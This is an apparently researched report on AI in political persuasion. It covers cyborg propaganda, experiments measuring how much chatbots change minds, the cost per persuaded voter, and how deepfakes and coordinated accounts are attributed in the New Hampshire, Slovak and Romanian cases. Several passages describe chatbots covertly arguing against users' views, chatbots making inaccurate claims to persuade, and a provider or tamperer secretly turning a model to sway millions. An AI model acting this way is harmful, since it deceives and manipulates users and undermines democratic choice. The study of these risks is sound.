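The main reason to call cyborg propaganda manipulation is that it hides the fact that someone is directing the posters, which deceives readers in the same way as astroturfing. Kunst and co-authors suggest that this deception may be a more serious wrong than using AI to write the posts, since people increasingly use AI to draft all sorts of things. They also worry that posters may become "cognitive proxies" who approve messages without thinking them through.

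Hidden direction also damages what a crowd can tell an observer. A large group's average judgment can be very accurate, but only if its members' errors are fairly independent. Suppose that n people are equally reliable and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the opinions of 5,000 people have a correlation of just 0.1, together they are about as informative as 10 independent opinions. The formula is standard in statistics and the numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a politician who reads 5,000 directed posts may have learned very little about whether the tax bill is a bad idea.

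Five thousand signatures on a petition show a politician that five thousand people were willing to sign, even though one person wrote the text. Directed posts from volunteers likewise show how many people were willing to post. The problem is that readers don't know a campaign organized the posts.

The empowerment argument starts from the fact that most people's posts reach almost nobody, while advertisers and influencers reach millions. Residents who oppose a company's plans for their town may be numerous and sincere but still go unheard. Coordinating lets them pool their influence, as workers do in a union. AI also helps people who have an opinion but write poorly, and it could let them compete with professional lobbyists. If they can edit the AI's draft, they remain its co-authors.

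In a dictatorship, the first person to criticize the regime takes the greatest risk, and a hub that releases thousands of messages at once would spread that risk. But the hub would hold a list of dissidents that the police would want. Governments can also use these tools to stage displays of loyalty.

Pooling also loses its value when everyone does it. Suppose two parties each have 1,000 supporters who post once a week, and both adopt an app that gets each supporter to post ten times a week. Each party's supporters still write half the posts, but there are ten times as many to read, and each one reveals less about its author. Kunst and co-authors expect such an arms race because a party that abstains would risk becoming invisible.

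### The four conditions

Kunst and co-authors conclude that the empowerment argument works only if four conditions hold together:

1. Contestability: poorly funded groups can use the infrastructure on materially the same terms as rich ones.
2. Transparency of the directive: participants can find out who is behind it, who pays and what the aim is.
3. Scope to modify: participants can substantially change the text before they post it.
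4. Accountability: the public can identify the organizer, who has the same disclosure duties as other political actors spending similar sums.

The paper argues that commercial systems fail all four, and that the infrastructure should therefore be more transparent, for example by requiring coordination apps to register as political committees. Its case on contestability is the weakest. It claims that near-free text favors whoever builds a hub first, but also that cheap software lets small domestic groups compete. These can't both be the main effect. Since the scarce resource is people willing to post, the advantage probably goes to organizations that already have members, such as unions and churches, or that can pay people to post.

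Applying the conditions to real campaigns exposes a gap in them.

| Campaign | Contestability | Transparency to participants | Scope to modify | Accountability | Does the audience know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan network | Relied on money from Moscow | Mostly; Adam told recruits who paid and why | Wording only | None; curators went by first names and deleted chats | No |
| Impact demonstration | Untested | Supporters join a named initiative | Yes, before pasting | Untested | No; the drafts don't mention the initiative |
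| Open phone bank | Needs volunteers and telephones | Yes | Some; callers can leave the script | Yes, if a registered campaign runs it | Yes, when callers say whom they represent |

The Moldovan recruits knew roughly whom they were working for, but the public didn't. None of the four conditions directly requires that readers learn when a post came from a campaign, although the paper treats that deception as the most serious wrong. An accountable organizer might file its accounts with an election authority, yet a voter looking at a neighbor's post still wouldn't know that a campaign had directed it. A fifth condition, that the audience can see when a campaign is directing a post, would fix this.

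### Scripts and phone banks

A phone bank, in which volunteers call voters and read from a campaign's script, meets that fifth condition. The matrix alone would place it beside cyborg propaganda, since a real person speaks words that a center wrote. But few people consider it a threat to democracy, because the caller normally names the campaign at the start and the voter can discount what follows.

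Volunteers who post a campaign's suggested text on social media are a less clear case. They may not mention the campaign, but in the past their identical wording unintentionally revealed its involvement. When a campaign uses a language model to vary the wording, readers lose that clue. The same volunteers sending the same message can then mislead readers more than before, even if every volunteer agrees with every word. A campaign can avoid this by asking them to add a short note such as "posting with the Smith campaign".

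Campaigns can secretly direct people without AI or social media. The Moldovan network also offered the BBC's reporter about $12 an hour to interview people in Chișinău for a poll in the name of an organization that didn't exist. The organizers trained interviewers to sway respondents and asked them to secretly record those who supported the pro-Russian opposition.

### Which facts decide a case

A campaign is centralized if its message changes on an organizer's command, however many real people carry it out. The most useful test is what would be left of the campaign without the organizer. In 2025, Moldova's election commission refused to register several parties connected to Shor. The curators then told at least some recruits to switch from Shor's Victory Bloc to another party, Moldova Mare, and to remove traces of the old allegiance from their accounts. Posters campaigning on their own initiative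 would have had no reason to do this together.

Evidence of this kind is rarely public, so investigators usually have to rely on other signs. A campaign is more likely to be centralized if it sets quotas, pays for each post or penalizes people for refusing. It is more likely to be crowd-sourced if supporters ignore some assignments, argue with the organizer in public or rewrite drafts to make a different argument. Payment matters more when the poster would not otherwise have defended the cause, because a campaign may also reimburse volunteers who would have posted anyway.

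Some facts that look important reveal little about whether someone is directing a campaign. A verified account shows that a real person exists, but not that they chose the message. AI-written text is equally weak evidence, because the residents opposing the company and the Moldovan recruits might both use ChatGPT. Sincerity doesn't settle the question either. Some of the recruits probably did dislike their government and would gladly have said so for free, but without direction they would not all have called the capital bankrupt in the same week.

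## How much each kind of persuasion moves people

Recruits in Moldova posted on command that their capital was bankrupt, but that doesn't show that any reader believed it. Researchers have mostly measured how AI changes minds through text conversations with a chatbot instructed to argue for a position. They usually ask people to rate how much they agree with a policy or like a candidate, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. A control group chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups, in points. A ten-point shift can take someone from mild opposition to indifference, which may not change their vote.

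### Conversations about candidates and policies

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and co-authors tested whether chatbots could shift voters' support for candidates before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that more than 2,000 people took part in the US, and that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. According to a news account on Brewminate, the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points, and the average effect in Canada and Poland was ten points. American voters may have been harder to move because they had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade.

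The largest experiment, published in *Science* the same month, had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of more than 700 policy issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). A conversation moved people by about 10 points on average. It was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message from the same model, which implies the message moved people by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

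Of the eight strategies the team gave the models, packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and demographics did little, as Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. But the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, a trade-off described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). A plausible reason is that a model told to keep producing facts runs out of well-supported ones. In the *Nature* study, chatbots supporting right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review.

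False claims can also contribute more to persuasion when the position itself is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. But when the researchers told a model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theory.

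### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had 21 days' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more. The canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved people 6.9 points, and AI moved people 5.9 points more.

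The researchers then tried to close the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This improved the debaters by one point, which could have been chance. But when the AI had to write about 50 words per message and take about a minute and a half over each, as the debaters had, it did no better than they did. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited.

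The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Listeners also had little ability to spot false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the same people had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A campaign that wants to use AI's advantage would therefore have to hold its conversations close to election day or repeat them.

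### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. The 14,779 participants, all UK adults, talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on the petition's website. The chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

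The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated across the conditions of each experiment. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model pick from all the others, which included stirring up emotion and asking people to plan when and how they would act.

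Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A chatbot can therefore produce a lot of political action without changing anyone's mind. However, signing a petition is a small act, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation.

The effect on charity donations was also strong at first and weak later. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants received a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Relative to a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

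### Why these results are mainly about centralized persuasion

In all of these experiments, somebody chose the position, instructed the model and found people to talk to it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model told to argue a side was clearly persuasive, while the same kind of conversation without the instruction had no detectable effect. A party running a chatbot to win votes therefore differs from millions of people asking an ordinary chatbot about politics.

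*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well a chatbot persuades people when it has to wait for them to raise the subject. The study divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used the same chatbot without the covert arguments. The third did the same as the second, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

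The 1-point effect does not show that covert arguments are weak, because it also reflects how few chances the chatbot had to make them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever mention economic policy. But a real operator would have just as few chances, so the 1-point figure is more realistic than the 21-point one.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which UK participants talked to identical chatbots but were given different disclosures. Those told that the chatbot was trying to persuade them were persuaded less. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI seems to have very little effect.

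In crowd-sourced persuasion, people see something like a student's poster in a feed and scroll past it or stop for a few seconds. The closest comparison in these experiments is the single written message, which had an effect of 7 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailoring or conversation was much more persuasive than one generic message. Because participants had agreed to read those messages, 7 points is probably far too high for a poster in a feed. But friends may persuade better than strangers, and the chatbots and experts in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. No experiment has measured how many votes a country's worth of amateur AI posts would change.

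### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A voter first has to receive a message, and then accepts or rejects it. Experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot skip the first step. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for that step and estimates the cost per persuaded voter.

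In two experiments with 10,417 Americans, a chatbot and a campaign-style video were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points a month later. The cost estimates use the one-month figure.

For video, the researchers assumed a price of 5 cents per viewing of an unskippable YouTube ad, which is what campaign practitioners said they had paid in 2024. They also asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain when people saw the ad in everyday life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. That reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 viewings, at a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

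For chatbots, the main cost is getting people to talk. The team spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. If 5% of conversations persuade someone, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48. The published version of the paper gives the range as $48 to $75.

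The comparison depends heavily on the 1%. Let r be the share of the ad's survey effect that survives outside the survey. The cost per persuaded voter in dollars is then

0.05 / (0.05 × r) = 1 / r

At r = 1% this gives $100, but at the experts' median of 14% it gives about $7. Ads become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot once r passes about 2%. At Google's own prices for these ads, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings, they would be cheaper even at r = 1%, costing $5 to $16 per persuaded voter. The chatbot estimates assume that all of the survey effect survives. The researchers say their assumptions are unfavorable to ads and generous to chatbots, so the comparison of $48 to $75 for chatbots with $100 for ads is best read as one extreme of a wide range. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who newly supports a policy in a survey, which is far from a changed vote.

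Chatbots have improved since. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four newer models raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. If that advantage lasts as long as the rest of the effect, it cuts the chatbots' cost by about a third. The ads would still be cheaper at 14%.

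Chatbots are also harder to scale up, mainly because it is hard to get people to talk to them. In the test that offered $1, 8,253 people saw the Meta ad and 73 of them (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers estimated that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce 57,000 persuaded voters. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues more generally that the effect of digital content depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it moves each of them.

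### An illustration with invented numbers

The following comparison is an illustration, and its numbers are not measurements. A party's chatbot contacts 1,000,000 people. Of these, 1% finish the conversation and 3% of those change their vote:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 300 votes

Meanwhile 5,000,000 people see political posts that ordinary users have made with AI, and 0.01% of them change their vote:

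5,000,000 × 0.0001 = 500 votes

The crowd wins, although each conversation is 300 times as persuasive as a post. But small changes in the assumptions reverse the result.

| What changes | Chatbot | User-made posts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 500 |
| 2% finish the conversation | 600 | 500 |
| The chatbot's effect fades to 15% of its size before the vote | 45 | 500 |
| The posts reach 1,000,000 different people, five times each, and repetition adds nothing | 300 | 100 |
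| Two-fifths of the votes that posts change go the other way | 300 | 100 net |
| Posts change 0.1% of viewers | 300 | 5,000 |

The 1% looks about right for a campaign that texts people. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which runs AI texting, says the firm sent 2.5 million texts in a year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. That is the firm's own count, and one person may have received several texts. The fading is in line with the drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the contest against expert persuaders, though a campaign could avoid much of it by texting in the last week.

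The 0.01% estimate for posts is much less certain. Earlier survey experiments that *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* uses as a benchmark found that campaign ads moved vote choice by 0.7 points, an effect that could have been due to chance. If a user-made post works as well as an ad, and between 1% and 14% of the effect persists outside the survey, then between 0.007% and 0.1% of viewers change their vote. That is 350 to 4,900 votes, though the true figure could also be zero.

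Which side the posts favor may matter most. A party's chatbot argues for the party, but people in a crowd usually argue for opposing sides, so their effects partly cancel out. Five million views of posts evenly divided between two candidates might change many votes without changing the result. The exception is a crowd that leans heavily one way, as the AfD's supporter accounts do on TikTok. Two rival parties with equally good chatbots could also cancel each other out.

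### Harms that a crowd can do without changing votes

Counting votes misses some of what a crowd can do. One possible harm is a false impression of what most people think. Suppose that a share p of people hold some view and post k times as often as everybody else. Their share of all posts is

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

If 10% of people hold a view and post ten times as often as everyone else, they write about 53% of the posts, and a reader who judges by the feed will take them for the majority. They don't have to lie or coordinate. AI can widen the gap in posting rates by making it easier for the keenest people to post, though it may also narrow the gap by bringing in casual contributors.

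An operation can deliberately create the same impression of consensus with AIPasta, which is posts reworded by AI. Dash et al. had ChatGPT reword messages from American disinformation campaigns, and people in their experiment tended to mistake the reworded posts for a real consensus. In most respects, rewording the messages was no better than copying them word for word at making people believe them.

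A second possible harm is mobilizing people who already agree. User-made posts spread largely among sympathizers, and the petition experiments suggest that sympathizers are the easiest people to move to action. They may not even need stronger convictions first. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that conversations designed to strengthen a view did so. The petition results come from a chatbot that spent several minutes on each person, so whether an AI-made meme can mobilize anyone remains untested. The conspiracy experiments also offer some reassurance that people who become more inclined to believe something don't automatically start promoting it. Talking to a model that promoted a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants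 then wrote, whereas talking to a model that debunked the theory improved the posts considerably.

The third harm is doubt about genuine evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit was made with AI, although thousands of people had been there. Such claims sound more plausible the more fakes people have seen, including fakes made as jokes. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) gave more than 15,000 American adults stories about real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Dismissing a story as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but was largely ineffective against video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may no longer offer the same protection. They also did not measure whether amateur AI content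 makes denials more believable.

The last harm is lower confidence in elections. In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) surveyed 1,003 US adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, people who said they often saw campaign material they suspected was AI-made had less confidence in the results. This evidence is correlational. Seeing fakes may undermine confidence, but people who already think elections are rigged may also be quicker to suspect that a video is fake. The surveys also recorded what people thought they had seen, so someone who wrongly suspected ten real videos would count as heavily exposed. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing randomly chosen people more synthetic material and then asking how much they trust the election results.

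### Whether the fears are overstated

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in 2025 that people had overestimated AI's effect on elections. They said political misinformation was plentiful before generative AI and is limited by how many people want it and notice it. Most voters pay little attention to politics, tend to rely on sources they already trust, and have loyalties that clever messages rarely shift. If so, making more or better content changes little. Simon repeated the core argument in September 2026, after the newer experiments, and called persuasiveness the "easy" part compared with getting somebody's attention.

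The newer experiments weaken one part of the case. In 2025 it was reasonable to think that a chatbot was about as persuasive as the campaign ads it might replace, but the best models now beat ads and expert humans in the same kinds of test, and they can get people to sign petitions. The part about attention has held up well. The eight-week experiment supports it directly, and David Rand, a co-author of the *Nature* study, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot in the first place "a high bar to clear" (AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026)).

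Campaigns tried to reach that threshold in the 2026 US midterm elections. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters despite being personally "pretty against AI" (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). One campaign got a response from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted (Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

Tadepalli also draws a broader but less secure conclusion from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and polls then underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that if the ads had worked, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead. But a poll would already include anyone the ads had persuaded by then, and the Republicans might have done worse without the ads. A four-point polling error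 would also hide an effect of a few thousand votes. The midterms are good evidence against an enormous effect but little evidence for or against a small one, which could still decide a close race.

An AI provider, or somebody who had secretly tampered with its model, would have much less trouble getting people's attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If ten million users who opposed a policy were exposed to the covert arguments used in the eight-week experiment, and the 1-point effect held, about 100,000 of them would come to support it. That is more than the 57,000 people a Meta campaign aimed at 130 million adults might persuade, and it would not require buying ads.

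## Attribution of content, accounts and sponsors

A minister who sees ten thousand posts attacking a tax bill needs some idea of where they came from to choose a sensible response. Attribution means establishing whether someone used AI to make the content, whether the accounts posting it act together, and who directs or pays for them. Each question needs its own evidence. The student's poster came from an image generator and has no sponsor, while the Moldovan recruits had a sponsor and could have done most of their work without ChatGPT. Showing that a hundred accounts act together doesn't establish who runs them. It could be a ministry, a company that sells fake likes, or a fan club.

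### Provenance marks and AI detectors

The most direct evidence that AI made something is a provenance mark, which is a watermark or signed metadata recording the use of AI. If the mark is genuine, AI was almost certainly involved. A missing mark proves very little, because people can crop out a watermark, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave the mark off. Anyone can also paste a visible watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it.

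Voters who find no mark may ask a chatbot whether content is authentic, but chatbots often answer wrongly. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The researchers had AI tools make fake election material, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Most got it wrong, even when they had generated the images themselves. The result was the same in a follow-up test after a California law began requiring AI companies to supply provenance data and free detection tools. By October, Google's Gemini had also stopped putting a visible watermark on its images.

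One fake in these tests was made with two companies' tools. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots. A provenance mark from either tool would be accurate but would not show which one had made the picture deceptive.

Specialists can do better than chatbots. After a cloned voice of President Biden phoned voters in New Hampshire in January 2024, the audio security firm Pindrop concluded that the voice came from ElevenLabs software. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, cites that analysis and a news report that agreed. But in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), a fact-checker at the news agency AFP says he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-made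 audio. He consulted outside experts and pointed to unnatural intonation. Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat adds that unreliable online detectors had led people to wrong conclusions about images, while other people dismissed things as AI without proof.

Even a perfect detector would not separate centralized from crowd-sourced persuasion, because both use the same generators.

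### Signs of coordination

Investigators used to detect networks of accounts by their identical wording, sudden bursts of posts, thin account histories and inability to hold a conversation. *Puppets or partners?* argues that language models can now avoid all four signs. AIPasta avoids identical wording, and bursts were never reliable evidence because ordinary memes also peaked around events such as Trump's conviction.

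The remaining evidence is behavior across many accounts over a long period. Olejnik and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that divide up roles, claims that move through the same sources in the same order, and changes of tactics after feedback. They also note that researchers outside the platforms often can't get the data, and that the pattern may become clear only when the campaign is over.

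Platforms can also look for shared infrastructure, such as accounts that log in from the same devices or addresses. Infrastructure is harder to vary than wording, but this method has two limits. In cyborg propaganda, supporters post from their own phones, and the only infrastructure they share is the organizer's app, which the platform may never see. In other cases, the shared infrastructure may belong to a seller of fake engagement with many customers. Finding the seller shows that the accounts act together, but not which customer hired the seller.

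### False alarms among a million accounts

Coordination detectors can also be wrong about most of the accounts they flag when few accounts are coordinated. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000,000 accounts post about an election and an organizer directs 2,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the directed accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1,800 directed accounts and 9,980 others, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

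In general, if the detector wrongly flags a share f of genuine accounts, the proportion of flags that are right is

1,800 / (1,800 + 998,000 × f)

Genuine users can unintentionally raise the false-positive rate, f, by copying one another's prompts, reusing a popular sound, tidying their posts with the same chatbot or joining in when a hashtag takes off. If f rises to 3%, the detector wrongly flags 29,940 people and only about 6% of its flags are correct, even though it is no worse at spotting directed accounts. For 90% of flags to be correct, f would have to be about 0.02%, or one genuine account in 5,000.

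A second check helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also catches 90% of directed accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, regardless of the first detector's result. Applied to the accounts already flagged, it leaves 1,620 directed accounts and about 100 genuine ones, so 94% of the remaining flags are right. But both checks may well flag an enthusiast who posts forty times a day in step with the party's news. If the second check wrongly flags 30% of the genuine accounts that the first one flagged, 2,994 of them remain, and only 35% of the flags are right. Such flags can help investigators decide which accounts to examine, but they are much too weak to support an accusation.

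### Evidence about sponsors

Payment records are usually the best evidence of a sponsor, because a bank or payment app made them for its own purposes and investigators can often demand them. They show who paid, but someone else may have given the orders. An AI provider's logs can contain the orders, as with the Russian instructions that the Godsin operator pasted into ChatGPT. Providers rely on such logs when they ban accounts, but outsiders have to trust the providers' interpretation.

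Leaked documents, such as GoLaxy's, can reveal a contractor's plans but rarely the results of those plans, and the leaker chooses what to release. Intelligence agencies can draw on sources that nobody else has, but they rarely publish the underlying material, so the public has to decide whether to trust the agency without seeing the evidence.

### New Hampshire, Slovakia and Romania

Three elections show how far investigators can get.

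| Case | Did AI make the content? | Who was behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall, January 2024 | Yes, a cloned voice | A political consultant, who admitted it |
| Slovak audio clip, September 2023 | Yes, according to fact-checkers and analysts | Not established |
| Romanian TikTok campaign, late 2024 | Not central to the allegations | Disputed |

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls used a cloned voice to tell Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair, who had nothing to do with the calls and was leading an effort to get people to vote for Biden. FCC investigators traced the path of the calls rather than relying on the caller ID. An industry group that traces robocalls identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company to carry some of them, and Lingo named Life Corp. On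 February 7, seventeen days after the calls, Life responded to a subpoena and pointed to a sister firm, Voice Broadcasting, and its client Steve Kramer.

Kramer is an experienced political consultant. Emails showed that he sent a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, at 8:57 on the Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for them. AI let the magician produce a convincing imitation of President Biden in a little over an hour, while the mass calls and false caller ID relied on much older technology. It isn't known how many people stayed at home because of the calls, but Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, so the number didn't affect the result.

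Even in this case, the motive is disputed. Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI and called it "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*), but the FCC concluded that he intended to defraud and cause harm.

The Slovak clip appeared two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023. It showed still photographs while the voices of Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Kőváry Sólymos traced it to the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, who had forwarded it from a private account called "Gabika Ha". Harabin had forwarded material from that account 27 times before, so he already knew the account, but the investigation could not establish who ran it. Peter Marček,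 a former member of parliament, then shared the clip on Facebook, where it reached its largest audience. It had more than 100,000 views in total.

The evidence does not establish that Russia was behind the clip. Many people suspected it, partly because on the same day the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of meddling in the election. The International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe* presents the affair as an example of how Russia wages information war. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti published the accusation at 11:43 Moscow time, or 10:43 in Bratislava. (The institute's account gives both 10:43 and 9:43.) The clip's metadata dates it to 10:04, so its maker was not reacting to the RIA report. A shared plan would explain the match in timing and theme, but so would the warnings of a rigged election that several Slovak parties had been making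 throughout the campaign. The Slovak official in charge of countering such threats said that he couldn't prove a connection.

The police investigation has not settled who the author was either. A prosecutor declined to open a case in January 2024, but a later update to Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) records that a prosecutor was investigating by March, when Tódová testified. None of these accounts names an author.

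AI mattered more here than in the other two cases because the clip depended on AI-generated voices. It is unclear whether the clip changed the result. Robert Fico's Smer party won by about five percentage points, and De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain far more of the outcome than the clip does. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, which made Fico's win look like an upset, but they probably missed Fico voters who wouldn't talk to pollsters.

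The dispute in Romania is about accounts and money. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on December 2 and annulled it four days later, after the president declassified intelligence files. PBS's *Top court annuls Romania's first round of presidential voting* (2024) reports that the files alleged a sprawling Russian campaign on platforms including TikTok and Telegram. The files described about 25,000 paid TikTok accounts and more than 100 influencers working for Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending (PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*). According to OSW's *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024), the files suggested that a "state actor" was involved and pointed to Russia only indirectly. They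 also named a Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, as having spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok.

TikTok's statements about pro-Georgescu accounts are hard to reconcile. ABC News' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers* reports that in December 2024 the company told European lawmakers about a pro-Georgescu network with only 1,781 followers. In 2025 it disclosed that 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had posted comments promoting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates that activity to December 2024, after Georgescu had won the first round. Yet TikTok also told Romania and the European Commission that it had neither found nor been shown evidence of the alleged 25,000-account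 network.

*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report from the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee, made that last statement public. The report accuses Europe of censorship (bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). Both the committee and TikTok, which the Commission was still investigating in January 2026, have an interest in the dispute, but TikTok also has the best data. Its claims could all be true if it made the denial before finding the larger network, or if it meant that nothing tied those accounts to Georgescu's own campaign.

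The funding is also unclear. Neag and Cristea (2026), in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate*, report that prosecutors still have an open case about funds that the National Liberal Party paid to promote its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, but that ended up promoting Georgescu. If that is what happened, an investigator who only traced the payments would have named a rival party as Georgescu's sponsor.

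On November 27, 2026, Romania's current president, Nicușor Dan, said that the court had annulled the vote over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence, according to Popescu's *VIDEO Nicușor Dan* (2026). On December 3 he said that Georgescu had links to Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign, according to 24 Канал's *Російський слід у виборах Румунії* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a candidate can benefit from a campaign that he doesn't direct and that isn't the legal ground for annulling his victory. None of the main allegations depends on AI, since bought comments, paid influencers and undeclared money would have been enough.

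### Exposure as a deterrent

Attribution hurts an organization mainly by making the fake identities it has built useless. Once editors know that a journalist doesn't exist, they stop accepting articles under that name, and the operator has to start again with a new one. Exposure can also lead to punishment, but less reliably. A jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, and he has said he won't pay the FCC's $6 million fine. He has also refused to pay the $22,500 that a federal court awarded three voters, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Lingo Telecom, which had a business to protect, agreed to pay $1 million. A government that expects to be accused anyway may not care much about either consequence.

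A crowd has little to lose from exposure because its members often hide nothing. Mark Kaye, a Florida radio host, posted his fabricated picture of a party under his own name and discussed it with the BBC. He had no sponsor or false identity to expose. Naming anonymous amateurs might scare some of them into stopping, but it would also expose people to harassment for jokes and opinions that may be legal.

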